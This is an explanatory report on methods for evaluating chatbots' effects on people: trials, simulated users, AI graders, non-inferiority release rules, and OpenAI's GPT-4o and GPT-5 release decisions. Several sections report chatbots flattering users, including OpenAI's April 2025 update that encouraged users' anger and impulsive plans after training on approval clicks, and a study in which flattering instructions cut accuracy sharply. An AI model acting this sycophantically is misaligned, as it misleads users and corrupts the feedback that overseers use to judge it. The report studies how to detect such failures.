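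Despite these weaknesses, the trial was useful, because a developer with only the records might have wrongly concluded that voice makes people emotional. In nearly 400,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found most emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. But when they assigned people to voice or text, the voice conversations were not clearly more emotional, and by some measures the text ones were more so. (People assigned to voice could also type, which blurs the comparison a little.) Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

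### Differences between people and changes within them

Researchers who can't assign people to chatbots can run a panel, surveying the same people several times. Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, surveyed active users of conversational AI in four waves, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. They asked whether people saw the AI as a tool or as a social actor, and how credible they found it.

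Within each wave, the two were linked through how much people enjoyed using the AI and how intelligent they found it. In the first wave, they were also linked through the sense of being with someone. Whether people mainly typed or spoke made no such difference.

A link like this can arise purely from differences between people. Suppose Ruth always enjoys chatbots and always finds them credible, while Maya never does either. Enjoyment and credibility will go together in every wave, even if neither woman ever changes. To separate the two possibilities, Klein and Utz used a model that splits each answer into parts:

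answer = average for that wave + the person's lasting difference from the average + the person's temporary departure from their own usual level

If the average credibility rating is 5 and Ruth usually gives 6, her lasting difference is +1. If she gives 6.5 in the second wave, her temporary departure is +0.5. The model tests whether a temporary rise in one measure predicts a temporary rise in another at the next wave. If seeing the AI as more of a social actor than usual made Ruth enjoy it more, and enjoying it more made her find it more credible, the pattern should appear in these departures.

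Klein and Utz found no support for such a chain over time. Their result is a reason for caution about the many one-off surveys that find a link between how people see a chatbot and how far they believe it. A developer who relies on one of these surveys and makes a chatbot seem less like a person, hoping that users will believe it less readily, may find that the change has no effect.

Such changes could still occur despite this result. An effect that lasts a few days would disappear between waves that are far apart, and effects are hard to detect when people's views hardly move. The panel also followed active users. Someone who catches a chatbot in a bad mistake, loses faith in it and stops using it may have had the largest change in trust, but is also among the people most likely to have left the survey by the fourth wave.

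## Can simulated users and AI graders stand in for people?

Studies with people are slow relative to how quickly chatbots are replaced. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested 15 chatbots on written cases in March 2026. When they tried to repeat some failed requests in August, Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer available through the service they had used. With time added for recruitment and analysis, a four-week trial could easily produce findings about a chatbot that nobody can use any more.

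Developers often replace people with language models when testing chatbots. A *simulated user* plays the part of a person in a test conversation, and an *AI grader* scores the chatbot's answers against written criteria. *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of ways to correct health misinformation, gives the cost and difficulty of recruiting people as the reason for simulating them.

### How such a test works

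Suppose the hospital wants to know whether chatbot B recognises emergencies. A developer writes a case file about a man who started lisinopril three weeks ago, has a dry cough and woke this morning with swollen lips, which can be a sign of a rare and dangerous reaction to the drug. The developer gives the file to a language model and instructs it to write as this man would. The model writes an opening message, and a program passes messages between it and chatbot B until the conversation reaches a set length or the simulated man gives up. The grader, another language model, then reads the conversation and answers a yes-or-no question such as "Does the chatbot tell the user to get emergency help now?" The developer repeats this with hundreds of files and reports the share of yes answers.

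Without careful instructions, a simulated user writes like a chatbot. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a mental health test, reports that early simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers told later versions to leave once they expected nothing more useful, and many then quit in apparent frustration. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated users that each have a private record of their case. A program removes each detail once the user has disclosed it, so the user reveals the case gradually.

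Real people are also unhelpful in ways that are hard to write into a simulated user's instructions. If chatbot B asked about other symptoms, a real patient might mention only that he had slept badly. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) looked for ten such behaviours, including contradicting oneself, misunderstanding and answering too briefly. Real users showed all ten. Simulated users showed two of them too often, repeating themselves and giving redundant information, and almost never showed the other eight.

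Researchers don't always check whether simulated users make the choices real people would. *Ask or Answer* had human annotators rate whether each simulated user matched its assigned beliefs and level of health literacy, and whether it kept to them. A simulated user could score full marks on both ratings and still make choices that no real patient would make.

### People with ten medical cases

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran the same test with people and with simulated users. Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed conditions that might explain each case.

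The researchers then assigned 1,298 UK adults at random to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. People in the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each person imagined being the patient in up to two cases, chose one of five health services and named the conditions they had in mind.

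When the researchers gave the models the full text of each case and the same questions, with no person involved, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right service about as often as chatbot users, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of people without a chatbot did.

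Part of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and chatbot users named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. The question about which service to choose didn't have this problem, because it had only one right option. People still did worse on it than GPT-4o and Command R+ did alone, though the difference for Llama 3 was not significant.

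### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where things went wrong.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Named one while talking with a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People did not always give the chatbot all the information it needed. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case, and in 16 of them the opening message left some of it out. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones case did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

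Two other people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. That detail may explain some of the difference in advice, which Bean and colleagues present as inconsistency in the model.

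More information was lost after the chatbot replied. In about half of the conversations where the chatbot named a relevant condition, the person's final answer didn't include one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The transcripts don't show whether people misread the chatbot or disbelieved it, but a comprehension test straight afterwards might have shown which.

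The chatbots also made mistakes. In one conversation, a chatbot gave a user part of a US phone number and recommended calling the Australian emergency number.

None of the participants had the illness they were asking about. Someone with real gallstone pain knows where it hurts without checking a case description, but may be too frightened to type a careful message. So the losses in everyday use could be smaller or larger than in the study.

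### Simulated patients who did too well

For the simulated version, Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient. They told it that it had no medical knowledge and asked it to use simple language and keep its messages reasonably short. In 300 conversations, ten for each combination of case and model, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time, well above the human results.

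Simulated patients were too successful overall, and they also gave little idea of which cases people would find hard, so a developer could not correct their results by subtracting a fixed amount. The researchers fitted a line that predicted people's success on each case from the simulated patients' success. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients did 10 points better on one case than another, people would be expected to do 10 points better too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a service, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, where the simulation was no guide to which cases people would find hard. The margins of error were wide because there were only ten cases per model, but none came close to 1.

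The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, either all ten patients chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one. A developer who saw ten successes out of ten would probably consider that case safe, although some real people would choose a wrong service.

Exam questions were no better as a substitute for people. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

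The study tried only one kind of simulated patient, and a better one might predict people more accurately. Telling GPT-4o that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove what it learned in training, so it may have recognised which symptoms mattered. *VeriSim* (2026) describes simulated patients who communicate less clearly, as real patients often do. These simulated patients lowered the diagnostic accuracy of the models tested by about 15 to 25 percentage points. Using them could bring average simulated scores closer to human ones, but a developer would still need to check that the cases they make harder are the ones people find hard.

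### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024, and a newer chatbot that asks better questions might lose less information. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a Huazhong University of Science and Technology trial completed in July 2025, enrolled 6,360 people. According to its registration, the trial compares people using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, with people using a search engine. It also compares people's answers with their own first guesses and with DeepSeek's answers alone, so it can address Bean and colleagues' question with a newer model.

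Other tests of newer models use no human participants. Weilnhammer and colleagues sent each chatbot a single message about a psychiatric case, typically about 560 words long and containing every fact needed to judge its urgency. The chatbots underrated the urgency of 5.5% of emergencies, but in every one of those cases they still advised an assessment within 48 hours. They also overrated the urgency of many less urgent cases. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, underrated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies. The two figures are not directly comparable because the cases and instructions differed.

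Few people would write a 560-word message that included everything important. More than half of the opening messages that Bean and colleagues read were incomplete, so the 5.5% measures how chatbots perform when messages are unusually complete. Weilnhammer and colleagues recommend also testing how chatbots perform when they have to draw the information out in conversation.

### Simulated conversations about friendship and burnout

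Simulated users can stand in for people more easily when researchers are studying what a chatbot writes than when they are studying what people will do with it. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured how often four chatbots showed 14 human-like behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions, a body or a childhood, or validating the user's feelings.

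Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 five-exchange conversations with each chatbot, on topics such as planning a trip or coping with burnout. Three AI graders checked every reply for 13 of the 14 behaviours, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two graders found it. A word count covered the fourteenth, the use of words such as "I" and "my".

All four chatbots mostly showed behaviours that build a relationship, such as validation. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first exchange, so single-message tests would have missed many of them. Using a different model to simulate the user, or making that user needier or more sceptical, changed the exact frequencies but not which broad types of behaviour were most common.

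The researchers then tested whether these scores predicted people's impressions. They randomly assigned 1,101 adults to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They instructed the first version to claim feelings, a body and a personal history, and the second to deny having any of these and avoid saying "I". In the simulated conversations, the first version had behaved far more like a human. People rated the first version 4.00 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.25 for the second, and described it in more human terms.

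The automated test correctly predicted which version would seem more human. But comparing two extreme versions of one model is an easy test, so the result doesn't show that the scores can predict smaller differences, such as those between two commercial chatbots or successive updates. When people rated whether the second version was conscious, the average was 3.23, slightly above the neutral midpoint of 3, even though that version had to deny having feelings. A grader that reads only the chatbot's words can't detect impressions that people form despite what it says.

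### Do AI graders agree with people?

To check their graders, Ibrahim and colleagues had three people label each of 924 exchanges. The table shows how much the people agreed with each other and how well the graders' combined labels matched theirs. Krippendorff's alpha, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Precision is the share of the graders' labels that matched the majority human label, calculated separately for "present" and "absent" and then averaged, with the more common label given more weight.

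| Behaviour | Agreement between people | Alpha between people | Graders' precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a personal history | 87% | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Validating the user | 70% | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Showing empathy | 56% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Claiming a friendship or romance with the user | 96% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Overall, the graders agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. This is reassuring for personal history but not for empathy, where people's agreement was barely better than chance, leaving little shared judgment for a grader to reproduce. The perfect score for friendship and romance is also weak evidence of accuracy, because such claims were so rare that a grader could have scored close to 1 by answering "absent" almost every time.

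People can disagree sharply about tone even after reading a whole conversation. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters judged the chatbots' communication skills in some of Bean and colleagues' longest conversations. When one chatbot didn't respond, one rater saw a technical fault and the other saw "hostile" behaviour, so no grader could have agreed with both.

AI graders do better on simpler questions. Weilnhammer and colleagues used one to sort chatbots' written advice by how soon it recommended seeking care. It agreed with human coders 81.6% of the time, about as often as the coders agreed with each other (82.6%). When the researchers ran the grader three times on the same advice, its labels were almost identical (kappa 0.988). A grader can therefore give consistent labels and still disagree with people on nearly one answer in five.

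Switching from human coders to an AI grader mid-project can also make results harder to compare. Gueorguieva and colleagues used human annotators to identify comforting tactics in their first study and a language model in their second. Their pattern of tactics fitted fewer of the chatbots' replies in the second study. The change of annotator may explain the drop, but the second study also used newer chatbots and different posts.

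Grading overconfidence requires knowing whether the answer was right. The chatbots tested by Weilnhammer and colleagues rated their own confidence as high in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency. A grader that scored only how certain the answers sounded could not have separated those 23 from the correct ones. Even a grader that had the right answers would not measure how certain the chatbot seemed to readers.

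Developers also have to decide which people a grader should agree with. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians' ratings clearly separated three chatbots, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably. The groups were tiny, but a grader that matched the physicians could detect medical errors well and still predict poorly whether patients would notice them. OpenAI's graded scores for emotional reliance have a similar limit, because they assess the chatbot's replies and not the user's attachment.

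### The check a substitute should pass

A developer should rely on a substitute only after it has predicted people's results for cases, chatbots and groups of users that weren't used to build it. Suppose the hospital adjusts its simulated patients until their results match those of 200 real patients who asked chatbot B about blood-pressure drugs. The match is weak evidence that the simulation will predict other results, because the hospital adjusted it to fit these ones. The hospital should next write down what the simulation predicts for questions about antibiotics, for chatbot A and for patients over 75, and only then run those studies with people.

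The predictions should also be more accurate than a simple guess. Suppose the simulation predicts that 70%, 60%, 75% and 65% of patients will make the right choice on four new questions, and the results with real patients are 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%. The predictions are off by 20 points on average. If the average in the hospital's earlier study was 55%, a guess of 55% for every question would be off by only 15 points on average, and the hospital would do better to ignore the simulation.

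A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot may care only about the difference between them. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes that simulations may correctly predict the direction of an effect but not its strength. The direction might be enough to choose the clearer of two warnings. But a hospital deciding whether to reject a warmer tone because it makes patients accept more mistakes would need to know how many more.

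A simulation that passes once may not work for the next chatbot. If a new version of B asks more questions, its success will depend on how patients answer them, so the hospital would have to watch some real patients answer before trusting the simulated ones again.

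## What result should hold back a release?

Suppose a city runs a chatbot that tells people which benefits they can claim and what they have to report. Its developer offers a friendlier version that gives the same advice. Yazan and colleagues found that a warm style can make people agree with wrong answers more often, so the city wants to test the new version on people before switching. It also has to decide what result would be bad enough to stop the switch.

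### Choosing the rule before seeing the results

If the city chooses its rule after the test, staff who like the new version can pick whichever measure makes it look good. Yazan and colleagues' data, for example, could support a case for or against a warm chatbot, because agreement with wrong answers changed significantly but accuracy did not. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the written rules Spotify uses for product changes. They note that companies seldom make such reasoning transparent, and that it often varies between teams.

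The city's main outcome is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Each person in the test gets one prepared wrong answer, such as that they don't need to report a cash gift from a relative. In real life, someone who believed this might later have to pay money back.

Wrong chatbot answers can make even professionals much less accurate. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult questions about food benefits in California. On the questions where the researchers sometimes showed a wrong chatbot suggestion, caseworkers got 38% right with no suggestion and 18.5% right when they saw a wrong one. On the easiest of these questions, accuracy fell from 75% to 29.7%. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

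Caseworkers also rejected good suggestions. Those with a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time still got only 76% of the questions right. The city therefore also needs to limit how often people reject right answers, because otherwise a chatbot that everybody ignored would pass.

Next, the city decides how much worse the new version may be. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers a month and people accept 30% of them. A rise of 5 percentage points would mislead 50 more people a month, and the city sets that as the most it could tolerate. Statistics can't settle this limit because it is a judgement about harm. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for drug trials, warns against choosing an arbitrary limit just so that a trial of affordable size can meet it.

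### How many people the test needs

The number of people depends on the difference the city wants to detect. *Power* is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people per version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who accept the wrong answer, and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and false-alarm risk. To tell 40% from 30%, the city needs 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 350 people per version. To tell 35% from 30%, it needs about 1,370.

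Suppose the city tests only 100 people per version, and 30 accept the wrong answer from the old version and 38 from the new one. The difference is not statistically significant, so the developer announces that the friendlier style is safe. The test was too small to rule out a large increase in harm, because the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the results, runs from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 21. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence of a difference, but never evidence that there is none.

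This mistake rewards poor testing, because a developer who tests fewer people is less likely to find a significant difference. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an update lowers a score by 20 points, the developer tolerates a loss of 5, and the measurement has a standard error of 10. A developer who released every update unless its loss was proven to exceed 5 points would release this one 56% of the time.

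### Testing for "not much worse"

In a *non-inferiority test*, the developer has to show that any worsening is smaller than the limit. The city would release the new version only if the whole confidence interval for the rise were below 5 points. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a developer using this kind of test would release the bad update less than 0.1% of the time.

If the true acceptance rate is 30% for both versions, the city needs 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.21) / 0.05², or about 1,320 people per version, for an 80% chance of passing. If the new version's true rate is 2 points higher, which the city would tolerate, the city needs about 3,700 per version, because the true rise is closer to the limit. The table shows what the city might do after testing 1,320 people per version, if people accept 30% of the old version's wrong answers.

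| Acceptance with new version | Change in points (95% interval) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | +1 (−2.5 to +4.5) | Release |
| 33% | +3 (−0.5 to +6.5) | Change the wording and test again |
| 40% | +10 (+6.4 to +13.6) | Withhold |

The difference in the second row is not significant, but the new version still fails because a rise of more than 5 points remains possible. If a new version passes for most users but fails for one group, the city could keep the old version for that group and release the new one to everyone else.

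Good updates can fail a test this cautious. Zhang and colleagues tried a strict version on small programs that read handwritten digits. Updates that were more accurate on average failed every time, because each digit had only 35 to 37 test images.

Careless participants can make a non-inferiority test too easy to pass. Suppose the true acceptance rates for the two versions are 30% and 40%, but 37% of participants pick answers without reading. They behave the same with both versions, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 6.3. A smaller difference makes it harder to show an improvement in an ordinary test, but it helps a harmful version pass a non-inferiority test. The risk is realistic, since 37% of the caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study failed an attention check, although the check was hard and those who failed it were not significantly less accurate.

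Retesting can also let a harmful version through. If the city tried 20 harmful wordings, each with a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 harmful updates and found that at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. When they made the test stricter to allow for the number of attempts, this fell to 3.0%. The city could instead use a small pilot to choose a wording, then test it once on new people.

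Tolerated losses can also add up over several releases. Four updates that each raised acceptance by 4 points could all be within the limit, but together they would raise it from 30% to 46%. To prevent this, the city could compare every new version with the original.

### Serious mistakes that nobody sees

Some misreadings, such as wrongly concluding that an appeal deadline can be ignored, are so harmful that even a few would matter. Suppose the city watches 300 independent sessions and sees no such misreading. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the city can't rule out a rate of about 1%. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of sessions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the rule for drug trials, also advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. The city could watch 3,000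 sessions and still miss the problem if it never asks people when their appeal is due.

If an event affects 0.15% of users, which is the rate OpenAI estimated for heightened attachment to ChatGPT, the city would need about 2,000 users (ln(0.05) / ln(0.9985)) for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. It would need nearly 16,000 users per version for an 80% chance of detecting that a new version had doubled the rate.

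These calculations assume that each session is independent, but sessions with the same person are often alike. Of Yazan and colleagues' 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. If each person gives m answers with an average correlation of r, then n answers in total are equivalent to only n / [1 + (m − 1)r] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 1,320 answers, ten from each of 132 people, would be equivalent to about 360 independent answers.

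Likewise, if the 300 sessions without a serious misreading came from 30 people who each used the chatbot ten times, the city should count people rather than sessions. It could then say only that probably no more than about 10% of people would seriously misread an answer in ten sessions. Repeated use also increases each person's risk. If the risk were 1% in every session, someone who used the chatbot ten times would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one serious misreading.

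### Vulnerable groups and multiple outcomes

An average can improve while a vulnerable group does much worse. Suppose 10% of users are claiming benefits for the first time. With the new version, they accept 45% of wrong answers, up from 30%, while everyone else accepts 28%, down from 30%. The overall rate falls from 30% to 29.7%, so based on the average, the city would release a version that misleads 50% more first-time claimants.

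The city should therefore name the groups beforehand and set a limit for each. People unfamiliar with chatbots might be one group, since Yazan and colleagues found that they did worse when the chatbot was wrong. The rule of three also applies within groups, so if only 30 of the 300 sessions involved first-time claimants, the upper limit for that group would be about 10%.

If a version has to pass the test in every group, the city doesn't need a stricter significance level for each test. A version that is too harmful for one group can be released only if it passes that group's test by chance, and testing other groups can't make that more likely. But each added test is another chance for a good version to fail, so with three groups and 80% power in each, it would pass all three only about half the time. To raise that to 80%, the city would need nearly 2,000 people per version in each group,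 or almost 12,000 altogether.

The opposite problem arises when any one of several improvements would count as success. If the city measured ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, a version that improved nothing would have a 40% chance of appearing to improve at least one. Schultzberg and colleagues recommend dividing the 5% among the measures meant to show success, but not among the limits a product must meet.

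Confusing these two situations can lead a developer to release a harmful update. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested an update that harmed one group by slightly more than the limit. A developer who held it back only if a test proved harm released it 92.7% of the time when checking one group and 99.7% when checking 32, because the correction for multiple tests required stronger proof of harm in each group. A developer who used a non-inferiority test released it less than 3% of the time in both cases.

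### When users like the worse version

Suppose satisfaction with the benefits chatbot rises from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5, while acceptance of wrong answers rises from 30% to 40%. The new version fails under the city's rule, even if the developer objects that users prefer it. People can rate a chatbot highly without knowing how reliable it is.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the same language model that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the ordinary version, with no special instructions, ended up right 59.6% of the time. The version told to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9% of the time, and the one told to flatter 8.7%. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. Satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accurate version and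 4.41 for the ordinary one. The flattering version's ratings did not differ significantly from the ordinary version's. A developer who looked only at satisfaction might therefore have rejected the most reliable version and missed the sharp drop in accuracy in the least reliable one.

The researchers measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so this doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers. The accurate version may also have been less tactful. But people can like a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with its advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment in which most users preferred a flattering AI because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

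Friendliness could still bring benefits, such as helping more people complete a valid claim. The European Medicines Agency accepts that a proven advantage may justify a modest loss elsewhere, but it does not let companies loosen the limit in advance by assuming that advantage. The city could likewise measure completed claims in the same trial. If 20 more people a month completed valid claims and five more accepted a wrong answer, the city might reasonably choose the friendlier version, depending on how badly those five were harmed.

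### Should an expert's objection stop a release?

Expert testers sometimes object to a model even when its test results are good, as happened before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update. Suppose the friendlier version of the benefits chatbot passes every test, but an experienced adviser finds it too soothing. When she plays a tenant facing eviction, it spends three sentences reassuring her before mentioning that she has ten days to appeal.

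The argument for letting her block the release is that the tests cover only problems somebody thought of beforehand. One transcript is enough to show that a problem exists, though not how common it is. Paid participants who are not facing eviction may also read more calmly than a real tenant would. If the old version works reasonably well, a delay may do little harm.

But experts disagree about tone, and some may simply dislike change. A tenant might read the whole reply because it began kindly, and then the adviser would be wrong about its effect. If she can't explain her objection, nobody can check it, and managers could use vague unease to block versions they opposed for other reasons. A delay also does harm if the new version corrects mistakes in the old one.

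Some published release rules leave little room for such an objection. Under the rule in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), software releases a version if it meets every target, rejects it if any score falls below a critical level, and holds it for engineers to examine if it narrowly misses a target. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a rule based on the estimated probability that a new version is worse by more than a set amount. People review the version if that probability passes one threshold, and the release is blocked if it passes a higher one. Under both rules, only poor scores lead to human review, so the soothing chatbot, which passed every test, would be released without it.

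A better rule would let the adviser pause the release if she could give an example and say what harm she expected. The city could then show the eviction reply to several hundred people, ask when the appeal was due and compare their answers with those of people shown the old version's reply. If the possible harm was severe and the city couldn't test for it in time, it should keep the old version. But if a version fails its tests, the city should not release it just because an expert likes it. A friendly chatbot can charm experts too, and a limit gives users little protection if anyone can waive it after seeing the results.

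## How have AI companies used such findings in release decisions?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update had done well in tests and users in a small trial had liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought it felt slightly off. The company began to roll it back four days after the release.

### The update that flattered people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) describes how the company reviewed updates at the time. The table shows the main steps and the result of each in April.

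| Step | What OpenAI did | The April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Ran the model on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| "Vibe checks" | Had experienced staff talk with the model at length | Some staff said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Checked mainly for help to malicious users, and for answers on subjects such as suicide | No test covered sycophancy |
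| Small A/B test | Gave the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

Only the A/B test recorded how ordinary users responded, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed that people tend to approve of flattery, so a flattering update should do well on such measures. OpenAI doesn't mention asking these users what they had understood or whether the chatbot had changed their minds.

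OpenAI had also used the same kind of data to train the update. During training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. If clicks favour flattery, training on them will make a model more flattering, and measuring the model by them will make it look better. An A/B test that relied on the same clicks was therefore poorly suited to detecting the problem.

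The testers' warning was vague. OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company hadn't told testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company gave its favorable metrics more weight than the testers' feeling that something was wrong.

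The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. The update flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Late that Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

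OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to its testers. This case is weaker evidence for trusting testers than it looks, because OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and doesn't say how often testers had been uneasy about the others. If they had thought every update felt slightly off, their unease would have done little to help OpenAI decide whether to release this one.

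In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, because people can stay satisfied with flattery. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, most users preferred the flattering AI.

OpenAI made a more important promise in the May account, where it committed to blocking launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality. It would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. Such a rule could have stopped the April update. But OpenAI set no numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't tell in advance which results would require it to hold a model back.

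### A test for emotional reliance

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, by then ChatGPT's default model, after working with more than 170 mental health experts on its replies to people in distress. It published the results in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (A system card is a document in which a developer reports the tests it ran on a model.)

Two of the tests were new. One covered replies to people who might be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other covered emotional reliance. In the emotional reliance test, an AI grader checks whether ChatGPT's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence on the chatbot or attachment to it. The score is the share of replies that pass. The August 15 version scored 0.507, and the October version scored 0.976. OpenAI ran the test on the August version retrospectively, because the test didn't exist when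 that version came out, more than three months after the company's promise about behaviour.

The jump in the score probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old model and a new one each mishandle 100 conversations out of 10,000, with only 20 in common. A test made from the old model's 100 failures would give the old model 0 and the new one 0.80, although neither is better overall. On the emotional reliance test, the share of failing replies fell by 95%, while OpenAI estimated more broadly that the update cut undesirable replies by 65 to 80%. The two figures don't cover quite the same thing, but one would expect a test built this way to show the larger drop.

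### A voice model with two different scores

Fang and colleagues found that people talked longer to a chatbot with an expressive voice, so it makes sense to check whether users come to rely emotionally on a new voice model. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 8, 2026) covers GPT-Live-1, for paying users, and a smaller "mini" version for everyone else. Both can listen and speak at the same time.

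OpenAI used two sets of prompts. The "production" prompts came from users who had agreed to share their voice conversations. OpenAI removed personal details, transcribed the audio, generated new responses and graded them. It made the "synthetic" prompts by generating text from its safety policies, including rare and borderline cases, and turning that text into speech. The table gives the scores for emotional reliance.

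| Prompts | Old voice model | GPT-Live-1 | Old mini model | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

With the larger model, failures on prompts from real users rose from 12% to 18%, while failures on synthetic prompts fell from 28% to 9%. OpenAI noted that the rise was not statistically significant and released the models, but it doesn't give the number of prompts. By the usual formula, a test would need about 550 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, or perhaps fewer if both models answered the same prompts. With a much smaller set, a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the larger model was no worse on real users' prompts.

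OpenAI attributes the difference to the prompts. The synthetic ones are written to present clear risks, while the real conversations in the production set are often more ambiguous, with longer histories and users who keep pushing. The company warns that good results on the synthetic set may not carry over to real use, and says that failures on the production set can be subtler and less severe. The results would fit a model that has learned to avoid the dangers named in the policy but is no better at noticing others.

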